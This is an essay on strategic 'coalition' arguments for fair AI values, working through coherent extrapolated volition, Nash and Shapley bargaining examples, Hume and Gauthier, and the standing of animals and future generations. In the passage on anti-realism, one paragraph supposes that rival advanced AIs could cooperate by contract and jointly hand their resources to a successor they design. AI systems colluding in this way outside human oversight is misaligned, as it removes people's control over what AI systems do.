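# Strategic arguments for fair AI values and the parties who have no bargaining power

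## Recognising a strategic case for fair AI values

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It doesn't settle whose goals those should be, and that question matters more the more powerful the system is. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in an interview with Rodriguez that in a world with a handful of superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than any person), those few would control the robot armies and the information people see. He therefore wants democratic processes to decide what such systems value. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Wiblin, gave a narrower reason for sharing the decision, which is that an AI would be less likely to be loyal to one head of state if several countries wrote its constitution together.

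A common view is that an AI's values should be a fair compromise among everyone with a stake in them. Some people hold this view because they think every person's interests matter and an AI that ignored some of them would do wrong. Others take no view about right and wrong, and favour a fair compromise only because they think it wins allies and prevents a war over who controls the AI. A coalition argument is a case for fair AI values that rests only on winning support and avoiding conflict. Who it covers depends on who can give support or start a conflict, so anyone judging or writing such an argument first needs to be able to recognise it.

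### Fairness without moral facts

Moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes, can seem to leave no argument for fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in August 2023, describes a common reaction that people want different things, whoever programs the AI ends up deciding, and talk of "higher justice" is sophistry. Someone who accepts this could easily conclude that the programmer may as well take everything.

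The step is bad for practical reasons, even for a thoroughgoing anti-realist. Suppose two anti-realists each want a powerful AI to serve their own values. Neither can show that the other is mistaken, because both think there is no fact to point to. But both can see that racing to build the AI first might ruin them, and that an AI that gives weight to both their values is better than an even chance of losing everything. So they agree to share, and neither has to believe that the other deserves half.

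*Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay by a self-declared moral anti-realist, applies similar reasoning to AIs themselves. It argues that sufficiently advanced competing AIs could probably cooperate very well by contract, without any real altruism, and might even jointly design a successor to which both would happily hand over their resources. The essay also warns that rivals can fail to reach fair terms that would benefit all of them, because an arrangement that is worse for everyone may be the only stable one.

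Two rivals who agree that an AI should serve them both still have to agree on what would count as serving each of them, which is partly a philosophical question. *Reminder: Morality is Unsolved* makes the point that metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, bears on what it means for an AI to share a person's or a group's values.

Anti-realism is separate from the coalition argument, though the two are easily confused, and knowing someone's metaethics doesn't settle which kind of argument they are making. An anti-realist may want an AI to protect hens because they care a great deal about them, whatever hens could offer in return, while a firm believer in moral facts may offer an enemy fair terms purely to avoid a war.

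### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a shared target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) set out as a plan for what to do with a superintelligent AI. To extrapolate somebody's volition is to work out what that person would want with better information and more thought. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his extrapolated volition is for box B. An AI running CEV would model all existing people as better informed, quicker of thought and closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where the resulting wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone would presumably object to being turned into paperclips. Where people might never agree, as on pizza toppings, the AI should leave them alone. Agreement also depends on how strong and settled the wishes are, so a strong, settled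 wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled wish of 60%.

In the later wiki article, Yudkowsky calls CEV far too difficult a target for the first such AI. He means it as something people can agree on now for a later AI, and much of its appeal comes from agreeing early. He compares it to two scientists disputing the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between would please nobody. Both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability, and they will accept it more readily before it has produced an answer.

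The same goes for values. Before anyone has computed the results, Alice would struggle to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated wishes and ignore Bob's. She would have to convince them that her wishes will turn out closer to theirs than Bob's will. If she can do that, Yudkowsky asks, why not extrapolate everyone? The 2004 paper has a blunter version, in which Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky invites readers to advise the programmers on what to do about Dennis, but says he will delete their own names from the advice. Readers who can't ask for the world themselves then have little reason to recommend giving it to Dennis.

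"Everyone" here means all people now alive, which Yudkowsky regards as a simple and obvious line to draw. Drawing it to suit one faction's moral views would invite what he calls a "slap-fight" over who gets to rule the world.

Some of CEV's defenders read that line as purely strategic. On their reading, the AI extrapolates the wishes of those whose coordination is needed to get it built, and being included does not indicate moral standing. Humans are included because they are a natural coalition that will ultimately control what AI systems care about. Cows are not, because nobody needs to coordinate with them, but they will do well under CEV if some of the included humans care about them. These defenders hold that anyone who calls this unjust to cows has confused morality with game theory.

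That reading depends on the distinction between a source of values and an object of concern, which also matters for the rest of the coalition argument. A source of values is a party whose own preferences help determine the AI's values. An object of concern is a party whose welfare counts only because some source of values cares about it. Under CEV, a farmer is a source of values and the farmer's cow is at most an object of concern. If every human stopped caring about cows, the cow's preferences would have no effect on the AI's values.

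### The argument in premises

Without the details of CEV, the coalition argument runs as follows.

1. Several parties want a powerful AI to serve their own values, and none of them can count on getting its way by force.
2. A fight over the AI would cost each of them a great deal and might leave all of them with nothing.
3. A party able to help or obstruct the project will support terms that promise it more than it expects from a fight.
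4. Among the terms that meet this condition, fair ones are the easiest to settle on, because each party can expect the others to find them obvious.
5. So a party that wants the AI to serve its own values does best to offer fair terms to every party able to help or obstruct.

Nothing in the list mentions what anyone deserves. Writers can easily drop the last few words of the conclusion, but changing "every party able to help or obstruct" to "everyone" adds an unstated premise.

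The second and third premises are somewhat persuasive even to people who dislike the likely result. Brian Tomasik wrote *CEV: a utilitarian critique* because he worried that CEV might permit vast suffering. He later added that he had become more sympathetic to compromise among value systems, since cooperation means giving up some of what you want "to avoid getting nothing at all".

The third premise is complicated, however, because an offer to one group can affect another group's support. If the Blues and the Greens hate each other, an offer to the Greens may drive away the project's Blue supporters, and a small powerful group's enthusiasm can help the project more than a large group's lukewarm consent. Whether a wider offer gains more support than it loses is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case.

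The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Equal weight for every living person is one simple rule, but there are others, such as weight in proportion to present influence or equal weight for every human who has ever lived. An investor or a head of state would lose a great deal of influence under equal weighting and might prefer to risk a fight. Defenders of the equal rule reply that it is easy to check and hard to haggle over, and that any reasonable division is so much better than war that it makes no sense to quibble over shares. This seems right for people who mainly want a good life in a much richer world, but it is less convincing for people who want the whole world arranged in a particular way, because growth alone can't satisfy all of them.

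### Power, threats and obvious choices

Bargaining power is the ability to make others better or worse off depending on whether they agree to one's terms. Its sources include armies, money, scarce skills and a vote in a close election. A powerless party is a being that has interests at stake but whose agreement or refusal doesn't affect anyone else's prospects.

How much a party can demand also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A note that Yudkowsky added to the wiki article in 2023 shows why this matters, though people sometimes treat it as a technicality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a "parliamentary" method for settling disputes between value systems, in which delegates bargain. In its original form, if the delegates fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this can give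 outsized bargaining power to a few delegates who sincerely want others to suffer.

If such people are 1% of the population, and everybody else scores a heaven at +1, an empty future at 0 and a hell at −100, the lottery is worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. That is worse than an empty future, so they would do better to let the 1% use every resource in return for a promise to do no harm. The 1% need no army to get this deal, because their threat comes entirely from the rule for what happens when talks fail. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. Anyone assessing a coalition argument should therefore find out what its author assumes will happen without a deal, because the formulas that turn disagreement points into shares need that assumption as an input.

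The fourth premise relies on the idea of a coordination point, also called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. This is an option people settle on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Two armies may stop at a river because both can see it and each knows the other can, even if neither believes the river is a just border. "Everyone alive gets an equal say" is supposed to be obvious in the same way, so that people can settle on it even if they don't think it is just.

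### The harmless-and-useless test

Writing about AI values often mixes strategic reasons with moral ones, sometimes in a single sentence. A fairly simple way to tell them apart is to imagine that the party a writer wants to include can't obstruct or contribute anything, and that nobody powerful would act on its behalf. Everything else about the party stays the same, including what it wants and how much it can suffer. If the writer's reason for including the party still has force, it is a moral reason, in the broad sense that it doesn't depend on power; otherwise it is strategic.

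The condition about powerful friends is meant to stop a party from relying on someone else's bargaining power. For example, "Include infants, or their parents will turn against us" gives a reason to include infants that depends entirely on their parents' power.

Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that even if AIs generally lack moral status, people may have reason to give them some control over their own values so as to foster cooperation. This reason is clearly strategic, because it would disappear if the AIs could neither help nor hinder anyone. The example also shows that a strategic reason can favour including a party with no moral claim, provided the party is strong enough, since the AIs in it are not moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake).

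The strategic reasoning in MacAskill's point about an AI constitution is harder to recognise because its aim, preventing a dictatorship, may be entirely moral. A country that helps draft the constitution can resist a text that would make the AI loyal to another country's leader. If the country couldn't resist, this reason for including it would disappear. The test applies to the reason for including a party, so a writer with admirable aims can still have only strategic reasons for choosing whom to include.

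Yudkowsky's wiki article defends equal votes for humans on behalf of programmers who want to be fair, don't want to be "jerks", and hope to avoid setting off a slap-fight about who rules the world. The hope of avoiding a slap-fight is a strategic reason, because it gives the programmers no reason to count somebody who couldn't fight, while the moral reasons, being fair and not being a jerk, still apply to him.

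Elsewhere he warns programmers that if they extrapolate only their friends, "you're being jerks to everyone else". This is a moral reason, because it would be no weaker if the people left out were completely helpless. Most readers would probably find it stronger in that case.

A harder case is his remark that the circle of living people "includes everyone in the current political process". Someone who loses all influence, and has no influential friends, is still alive and so still inside the circle. But the appeal of the circle was that people with influence could agree on it. That reason is strategic, and it covers the powerless person only because he happens to be inside the circle. If another circle were just as simple but left him out, the programmers would have no strategic reason to prefer the first.

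Yudkowsky nearly applies the test himself. He imagines that 90% of humanity would, even after extrapolation, endorse a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves, and that this 90% had neither supported the AI project nor even permitted it. He observes that fear of losing their support then can't be the builders' reason for giving them a vote. Fairness is a separate consideration, and he immediately adds that the builders would also have to think about fairness to the artificial people.

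### The parties at issue

Some groups have a great deal at stake in an AI's values but little or no bargaining power. Future generations are the largest. In 2004 Yudkowsky compared the six billion people then alive with a future of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives". People who don't exist yet can't join or leave a coalition today. Animals can't negotiate. Digital minds, which would run on computers and may or may not be moral patients, could one day be formidable bargainers, but a mind has no leverage if its owner can pause or delete it at will. *Taking into account sentient non-humans in AI ambitious value learning* notes that proposals such as CEV have concentrated on what humans would want, although an AI's choices could also affect animals and possible digital minds.

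Politically marginal people are a different case because they are living humans, and CEV would draw on their values. A stateless refugee or a member of an isolated tribe can voice an objection to a plan, but the objection seldom changes what anyone else can expect to get.

Under the coalition argument, the builders of an AI make an offer to every party able to help or obstruct them. Does the argument give the builders any reason to extend that offer to these four groups, and if not, what other reason could they have?

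## Calculating what a party without bargaining power receives

Bargaining theory has standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, and a small made-up case shows what they give a party with no power. Suppose two blocs of countries, A and B, must agree on the use of 120 units of some resource that a powerful AI will control. If they fail to agree, they fight, most of the resource is wasted, and each bloc gets 20 units. A third party, C, would benefit from the units as much as either bloc would. But C is powerless, meaning it can't block a deal or contribute to one, and it gets 0 if they fight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each party cares only about its own share and values every unit equally.

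The disagreement point is therefore 20 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. An agreement saves 80 units that a fight would destroy, and the formulas differ in how they divide those 80.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people should expect to gain from the chance to bargain. He assumed that they know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining, and he measured each person's gain from what that person would have without a deal. He then set three conditions for a solution:

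- The bargainers don't settle for a deal if another available deal is better for both.
- If some options disappear but the deal they would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. If A gets *a* units and B gets *b*, the rule is to maximise (*a* − 20)(*b* − 20) with *a* + *b* = 120. Substituting *b* = 120 − *a* gives (*a* − 20)(100 − *a*), which is largest halfway between 20 and 100, at *a* = 60. So A and B each get 60 and gain 40. The product of their gains is 1,600, compared with 1,500 for a split of 70 and 50.

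Nothing remains for C. If A and B gave C 10 units and kept 55 each, the product would fall to 35 × 35 = 1,225, so the rule excludes even a small gift. The result would be the same if C were starving, or if C were a billion beings instead of one, because neither fact appears in the expression.

Needing the units more doesn't get A or B a larger share either. In Nash's theory, multiplying one person's utility by a positive constant makes no substantive difference. If each unit mattered ten times as much to A as to B, every product would be ten times as large and the best split would still be 60 and 60. A better fallback does increase a party's share. If A could expect 50 from a fight and B still 20, a deal would add only 50 units, and A would get 75 and B 45.

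### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had a different way of dividing gains, based on what each party adds to a group. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it by imagining the parties joining in a random order. Each party receives the average amount by which its arrival raises what the group can be sure of getting.

Applying this to the example requires the worth of every possible group. A alone can secure 20, B alone 20 and C alone 0. A and B together can secure 120. Adding C to a group does not change its worth, so A and C can secure 20, B and C 20, and all three 120. The three parties can join in six possible orders.

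| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The result is again 60, 60 and 0. This suggests that C's zero isn't a quirk of multiplying gains. The agreement isn't very surprising, though, since both methods use only what the parties can do for or to one another.

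Poverty alone doesn't put a party in C's position. One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield but doesn't work, and peasants who own no land. Suppose there are two peasants and each would add 60 to the crop. The landlord then gets 60 and the peasants get 30 each, because the field is useless without them. In another example, each trader holds one glove, and only a matched pair has value, which is a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, each owner of a right glove gets about 17 cents, even though a competitive market would drive the price of right gloves to zero. Shapley remarks that traders on the crowded side of such a market might raise the price by having some of their group withdraw, but C has nothing to withhold.

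Shapley also warns that the method is suitable only if the worst threats against a group do very little harm to the people making them. This limitation matters here, since a war over an AI would greatly harm both sides, and a more careful model might give less weight to the threats that A and B can make. That could move units between A and B, but it couldn't help C, whose contribution would still be 0 in every order.

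### The null-player axiom

Game theorists call a party like C a null player because it adds nothing to any group it joins. Shapley showed in 1953 that his value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) lists them as efficiency (the shares add up to the whole), linearity (payoffs from two games combined are the sum of the payoffs from each), symmetry (parties that contribute equally to every group get equal shares) and the null player property (a null player gets zero).

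So one of the axioms sets C's payoff at zero, and citing the Shapley value to prove that a party with nothing to contribute should get nothing is circular. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues think the axiom rests on a moral assumption that many people would reject, and point out that it would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. They replace it with a weaker axiom. Suppose A and B discover another 30 units without C's help. Shapley's axioms don't allow C's payoff to change, while the weaker axiom allows a change that depends only on the size of the discovery, not on which bloc made it.

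With this replacement, the four axioms allow a range of rules instead of one. Each puts weight α on equal division and 1 − α on the Shapley value. In the example, equal division gives everyone 40, so C gets 40α while A and B get 60 − 20α each. If α is 0.25, C gets 10 and the blocs get 55 each. But the axioms also allow α to be negative, so they don't guarantee C a share. At −0.25, C would have to give up 10 units and each bloc would get 65.

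The solidarity value, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik introduced in 1994, gives a null player more. It credits each member of a group with the group's average marginal contribution, so a null player gains from having productive partners. C would get 25.56 units under this rule, and the blocs would get 47.22 each.

A and B would do better to reject both rules and make their own deal, because together they can secure all 120 units without C. They would get only 110 with α at 0.25 and about 94 under the solidarity value. Any other rule that gives C more than zero would also leave them with less than they could get on their own. There may be excellent moral reasons to adopt such a rule, but those reasons can't come from a coalition argument, which is based only on what A and B stand to gain.

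### Giving C a seat

Now suppose that C joins the bargaining and can veto any deal. If C refuses, A, B and C get 20, 20 and 0. Nash's paper deals with two bargainers, but the usual extension multiplies every bargainer's gain, so the rule is now to maximise (*a* − 20)(*b* − 20)*c* with *a* + *b* + *c* = 120. The three parties divide the 80 saved units equally, at 26.67 each. A and B therefore end up with 46.67 each and C with 26.67. Each bloc gets 13.33 less than it would if C were not in the bargaining.

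The Shapley value changes in the same way. Without C's consent, A and B can now secure only their fallbacks, which total 40. C therefore adds 80 when it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise, so its average is again 26.67.

The only change is that a deal now requires C's consent; C is no needier or more deserving than before. C's own values now help determine the outcome, whereas previously C's interests counted only if the other parties cared about them. The Nash formula divides the gains evenly among the listed parties, but whoever sets up the problem must first decide who belongs on the list.

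A writer can easily make this decision without noticing, because including *c* in the product has the same effect as giving C a veto. Any division that leaves C with nothing makes the product zero, so it can't be the maximum.

The result also depends heavily on the number of seats. If eight parties like C had seats, each would get 8 units and A and B would get 28 each. With 98 such parties, A and B would get 20.8 each, hardly more than they could expect from a fight. If C is a population of a million beings, it would get 26.67 units in total with one seat for the whole population, but nearly all of the 80 units with a seat for each being. Saying that C should be "included" is therefore ambiguous unless the number of seats is specified.

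Once C has a veto, A and B benefit from bargaining with it, since each gets 46.67 units with a deal and only 20 without one. But they have no reason to grant the veto, and each would give up as much as 13.33 units to keep C out of the bargaining. If C could obstruct the project, it would in effect already have a place in the bargaining. Otherwise, that place and any guaranteed minimum for C have to come from someone outside the bargain or from a moral commitment.

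### Hume's weak creatures

Philosophers reached this result without the formulas, and some of them accepted it. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that justice owes all its merit to its usefulness. He imagined different circumstances of human life and asked whether justice would still be useful. People would have no need for property if nature supplied everything they could want, or if they cared about strangers as much as about themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, they would put self-preservation before justice.

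Hume then imagined a species living among human beings, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently. But justice would place no restraint on how people treated them, and the creatures could have no rights or property. Human permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

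To apply Hume's remark about possessions to the example, suppose C starts with 15 of the 120 units. If A and B can take those units without losing anything, the units are part of what the two blocs divide between themselves, so C's fallback is still 0 and its possessions give it no bargaining power.

The requirement of rough equality was new in 1751. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume's earlier *Treatise* made justice depend only on moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. She also notes a gap in his reasoning, since a being can benefit from rules it had no part in making. Children, for example, can have rights under laws they didn't write. On her more charitable reading, Hume means that the weak creatures can't depend on their superiors' rules to protect them. C's zero is best understood in the same way, as what C can count on from the bargain. C may still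 receive something as a gift.

Hume thought that humans plainly held this position of superiority over animals. Europeans' greater power, he wrote, tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the people he called "barbarous Indians", and they threw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity". This example is awkward for his view that humanity protects those whom justice leaves out, because the Europeans had abandoned both. He also thought that men had the force to keep women in a similar subjection, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance through charm and social skill.

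Later readers disagree about who else the weak creatures might be, and Zagorac (2015) surveys their answers in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Martha Nussbaum thinks that Hume's criteria exclude women and people with disabilities as well as animals, while Simon Hope takes the word "species" to mean that no human being is weak enough to qualify. Brian Barry observed that human beings could be the weak creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology. Zagorac concludes that, whoever the vulnerable are, what Hume calls humanity is not enough to protect them.

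### Gauthier's exclusion

Hume's view is an early form of justice as mutual advantage, the theory that just rules are those self-interested parties would accept because each gains from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, David Gauthier gave the most complete modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who take no interest in one another's welfare would still have reason to accept moral constraints, because each is better off cooperating under them.

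Under Gauthier's rule, which differs from Nash's, the parties measure each party's concession as a fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain, and choose the division that makes the largest fraction as small as possible. In the example, A could hope for at most 100 units, since B won't take less than 20. At 60, A has conceded 40 of a possible gain of 80, or one half, and so has B. Any other split would make one of them concede more than half. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem and proposed making the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, but with these numbers the answer is still 60 each.

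His later view also requires the outcome to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no party could get more without another getting less. This requirement doesn't help C. A division of 60, 60 and 0 already meets it, because C can gain only if A or B loses.

Gauthier did put one limit on the bargain's starting point, that nobody may bring to it gains they made by leaving others worse off. If 10 of A's 20 units had come from robbing B, the bargain would start with A at 10 and B at 30, and end with A at 50 and B at 70. But C had nothing for anyone to take, so correcting for past robbery leaves C at zero.

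In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes a summary by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who writes that Gauthier takes "the hard line" that animals, children, the severely disabled and future generations are not parties to the agreement. These groups don't take part because they offer present, able-bodied adults no benefit that those adults couldn't get without their agreement, which is the definition of a null player.

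Gauthier expected readers to find this repugnant. He wrote that those who object that the view violates their moral intuitions should ask what weight the objection can have "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice".

This reply is reasonable given Gauthier's aim, which was to derive morality from rational self-interest without moral assumptions. The belief that C matters for its own sake is such an assumption, so he couldn't use it to correct the result without giving up the derivation. But his reply holds only if all of morality reduces to rational choice. A reader who is more confident that torturing a helpless animal wrongs the animal can reject that reduction because it implies otherwise. Such a reader still can't keep the purely strategic premises and add C to the conclusion just because leaving it out feels wrong.

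Some philosophers in Gauthier's tradition dispute the exclusion. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that the theory can require decent treatment for many animals and is more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggests. In an earlier article, *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) recognised that this protection depends on how much bargaining power the animals' human advocates have. Relying on advocates changes the example, because it adds a bargainer who cares about C. Van Schoelandt holds that a mutual-advantage theory can protect vulnerable people but can't guarantee that protection, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask.

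### Common errors

If a calculation gives everyone equal weight at the start, an equal result comes from that assumption, not from bargaining. For example, C receives 40 units if A, B and C each begin with a claim to a third of the total. Calling equality a coordination point doesn't solve this problem. A and B need an obvious place to settle because each can refuse a deal, but "half each" is at least as obvious to them as "a third each".

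Appeals to symmetry have the same weakness. Nash's symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill, and without it even A and B might not split evenly. If A were tough enough to take three quarters of the gains, A would get 80 and B 40. Theorists like Gauthier also assume that the parties start in symmetrical positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher argues that they aren't entitled to this substantive assumption, while Johanna Thoma defends it. Whoever is right, the strategic reason for a fair starting point doesn't extend to C. As Cohen explains, the starting point has to be fair in Gauthier's theory because the parties would otherwise refuse to bargain, but A and B lose nothing if C refuses.

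Another mistake is to list C as a bargainer without saying why. This often happens in proposals where delegates for every affected group negotiate the AI's values. A reader can catch it by asking what happens to A and B if C's delegate walks out. If the deal goes ahead unchanged, C has no bargaining power, and the author should redo the calculation without C as a bargainer. If the deal collapses, somebody has given C a veto worth 26.67 units, and the author needs to explain who would do that and why A and B would accept it.

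People also overlook that a party with a low fallback can still have bargaining power. Suppose a fight would leave A with 0, just like C, while B would still get 20. A deal would now save 100 units, leaving A with 50 and B with 70. A is worse off than before but still does far better than C, because B can't have a deal without A. So to work out what a coalition argument gives a group that would lose everything in a conflict, one also has to know whether anyone needs its agreement.

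C's zero doesn't show that C has no moral claim, because the calculation used no information about what C deserves. John Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A defender of the coalition argument can accept that objection and still use the numbers to predict what A and B will agree to, as long as they don't call the result fair to C.

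## Applying the test to animals and future generations

Animals seem different from C, the party that nobody needs in the example. Bees pollinate crops, hens lay eggs, and a swarm of locusts can ruin a harvest. If the coalition argument covers every party able to help or obstruct, a writer might hope to extend it to animals for these reasons.

### Useful but unable to refuse

Animals can affect people without having bargaining power, because an effect gives bargaining power only if it depends on whether others accept one's terms. A beekeeper can refuse to bring hives to a farmer's orchard unless the farmer pays, but the bees can't set conditions. They visit the orchard if they are nearby and it is in flower, regardless of how people decide an AI should treat insects.

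In the example with two blocs, A and B each get 20 units if they fight and 60 if they agree. Suppose that A also keeps hens, which add 10 units to A's holdings with or without a deal. A's fallback rises to 30, and the total under a deal rises to 130. A deal still saves 80 units, which the blocs split equally, so A gets 70 and B gets 60. A receives all 10 units that the hens produce.

Now suppose the hens could withhold their eggs. They would add 10 units whenever they joined a group that already included A, which happens in half of the possible orders, so their Shapley value would be 5. They lay the same eggs in the first version, where they can't withhold them. Listing the hens as a player, like giving C a seat, already assumes that they can refuse. In Shapley's own example of the landlord and the peasants, the crop depends on the field as well as the workers, but the field isn't a player,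 and the landlord receives the payment for what it contributes.

Usefulness does bring some protection. A has a reason to feed the hens for as long as extra feed brings in more than it costs, just as A has a reason to oil a tractor. Cohen gives the stranger example of the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva yields compounds for treating diabetes. Self-interested people might well agree to forbid needlessly killing these lizards, and especially killing all of them. But the rule would be there for the sake of the drug, so this reason for it would disappear if chemists learned to make the compounds without lizards.

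Dangerous animals are in much the same position. Villagers have a reason to fence out a tiger that attacks anyone who comes near, but no reason to bargain with it, because no offer would change what it does. Some animals do respond to how people treat them. A horse may kick a rider who beats it and carry one who doesn't, so it has a little leverage, and the rider has a selfish reason not to beat it. But the horse can't respond to the values of an AI it knows nothing about, so the AI's builders gain nothing by giving the horse a say in those values.

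Cohen cites an argument by C. Tucker and C. MacDonald that many animals can agree to restraint and could therefore be parties to a contract. He sees little convincing evidence for this, and adds that people usually think they owe something to more animals than have any chance of having such abilities. He allows that dolphins and some great apes might be rational agents to some extent. But even a chimpanzee that keeps a bargain with its keeper can't help or hinder an AI project by giving or refusing consent.

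### Why CEV leaves out mammals, distant beings and the dead

In his wiki article on CEV, Yudkowsky asks why the AI should extrapolate only living humans and not all mammals. His first answer is that people could be wrong to think that mammals matter much morally. If mammals do matter, he argues, the extrapolated humans will work this out and protect them anyway, whereas giving mammals votes from the start could make a mistake permanent. His second answer is that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, and might outvote humanity to choose a world where they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals. His third is that not everyone cares about animals, and those who do should use their own share of influence to protect them.

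Yudkowsky then points out that the first two answers would equally justify the builders in extrapolating only themselves. By the same reasoning, the builders could be wrong to think that other people's wishes should count, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will give those wishes weight. Other people's wishes might also contain something horrible. To guard against that, he suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result of extrapolating humanity as a whole.

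But the same safeguard would work for animals. They could be extrapolated too, and the contributors could reject a monstrous result. Yudkowsky replies that mammals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they won't get angry at people who try to take over the world with no concern for fairness. So they aren't part of the coordination point that gives everyone a vote.

We can sort these reasons by running the harmless-and-useless test backwards, supposing that mammals could wreck the project and asking which reasons for leaving them out would remain. The worries about moral error and strange wishes would be as strong as before, so they aren't strategic. The argument that mammals have no support to withdraw would no longer apply, so it is strategic. His appeal to people who don't care about animals is mixed, since he wants to avoid a fight but also to be fair to humans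 who disagree. Since the first two reasons would also exclude most of humanity, the strategic reason is the main basis for treating humans and other mammals differently.

He gives similar answers about intelligent beings who may exist elsewhere in this universe or in others. Many of them might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive. Humanity's extrapolated wishes can still include these beings if that is a good idea, and they "aren't here to protest" if the builders leave them out.

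The dead are the most revealing case because their wishes would be much less alien than those of wasps or mammals, and some of them helped. Yudkowsky names I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, and admits that one can't exclude him for having contributed nothing. Yudkowsky's remaining reasons for excluding the dead are that it is simple to draw a circle around living people and that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

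Good's ideas may be more useful to the project than those of many living researchers, but the builders already have them and he can't take them back. His position is therefore like that of the hens. The coalition argument gives the builders a reason to treat a party fairly only if that party can still withhold help. Past help gives them no such reason unless they need to show living helpers that they return favors.

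A better argument than the strategic one for denying animals a vote is that it's hard to say what extrapolation would mean for a hen. A hen that could follow a moral argument would have a mind so unlike a hen's that its conclusions might have little to do with the hens now alive. If every animal had a vote, the outcome for humans and hens would depend on billions of guesses about how to extrapolate animals. A hen also may not need a vote. It needs food, space and freedom from pain, and an AI could provide these while treating the hen only as an object of concern. Someone who loves animals could sensibly prefer this to giving them a vote.

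This seems a good reason not to make animals sources of values, but it doesn't settle whether their welfare should depend entirely on what humans turn out to want. Yudkowsky is untroubled by that dependence because he thinks the right thing for people to do is roughly what they would want after extrapolation. On this view, if the extrapolated humans decide not to care about mammals, then it was a mistake to insist on caring about them. This won't reassure readers who think that humans could know everything, reason well and still treat animals wrongly. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a "sentientist" version of CEV that would also include sentient non-humans.

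The coalition argument gives an AI's builders no reason to make animals sources of the AI's values. It gives them a reason to look after animals only if someone with power benefits from it or happens to care about the animals. This conclusion would change only if an animal could help or obstruct the project and could decide which to do based on the AI's values.

### Future people and the chain of bargains

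Future people will be able to understand an offer, but they will be born too late to answer it. People alive today can do enormous harm or good to the people of 2200, who will be able to do almost nothing in return beyond honouring or damaging the reputations of the dead, or abandoning projects the dead cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this imbalance of power as permanent, unlike power among contemporaries, which can shift. A group that is weak today may be strong in thirty years and remember who cheated it.

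One of Yudkowsky's reasons for counting young children is that they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason also applies to their unborn grandchildren, but it is a moral reason by the harmless-and-useless test.

*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) describes what self-interest would lead to if generations never overlapped. Nearly every generation would prefer that all generations limit pollution rather than that none do. But each generation does better for itself by polluting, whatever the others do. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

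Gardiner considers the problem between generations worse than a Prisoner's Dilemma among contemporaries, for two reasons. First, the first generation gains nothing from a general policy of restraint, because nobody came before it to pollute, and if it pollutes, its successors have no reason to hold back either. Second, contemporaries can escape the dilemma by agreeing on penalties for cheating, but generations that never coexist can't penalise one another.

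Generations overlap, and Gauthier thought this could give future people an indirect place in the agreement. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) quotes his remark that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone cooperates with both older and younger people. The younger people will later need the cooperation of people younger still, so the terms they can accept now depend on the terms they expect to need later.

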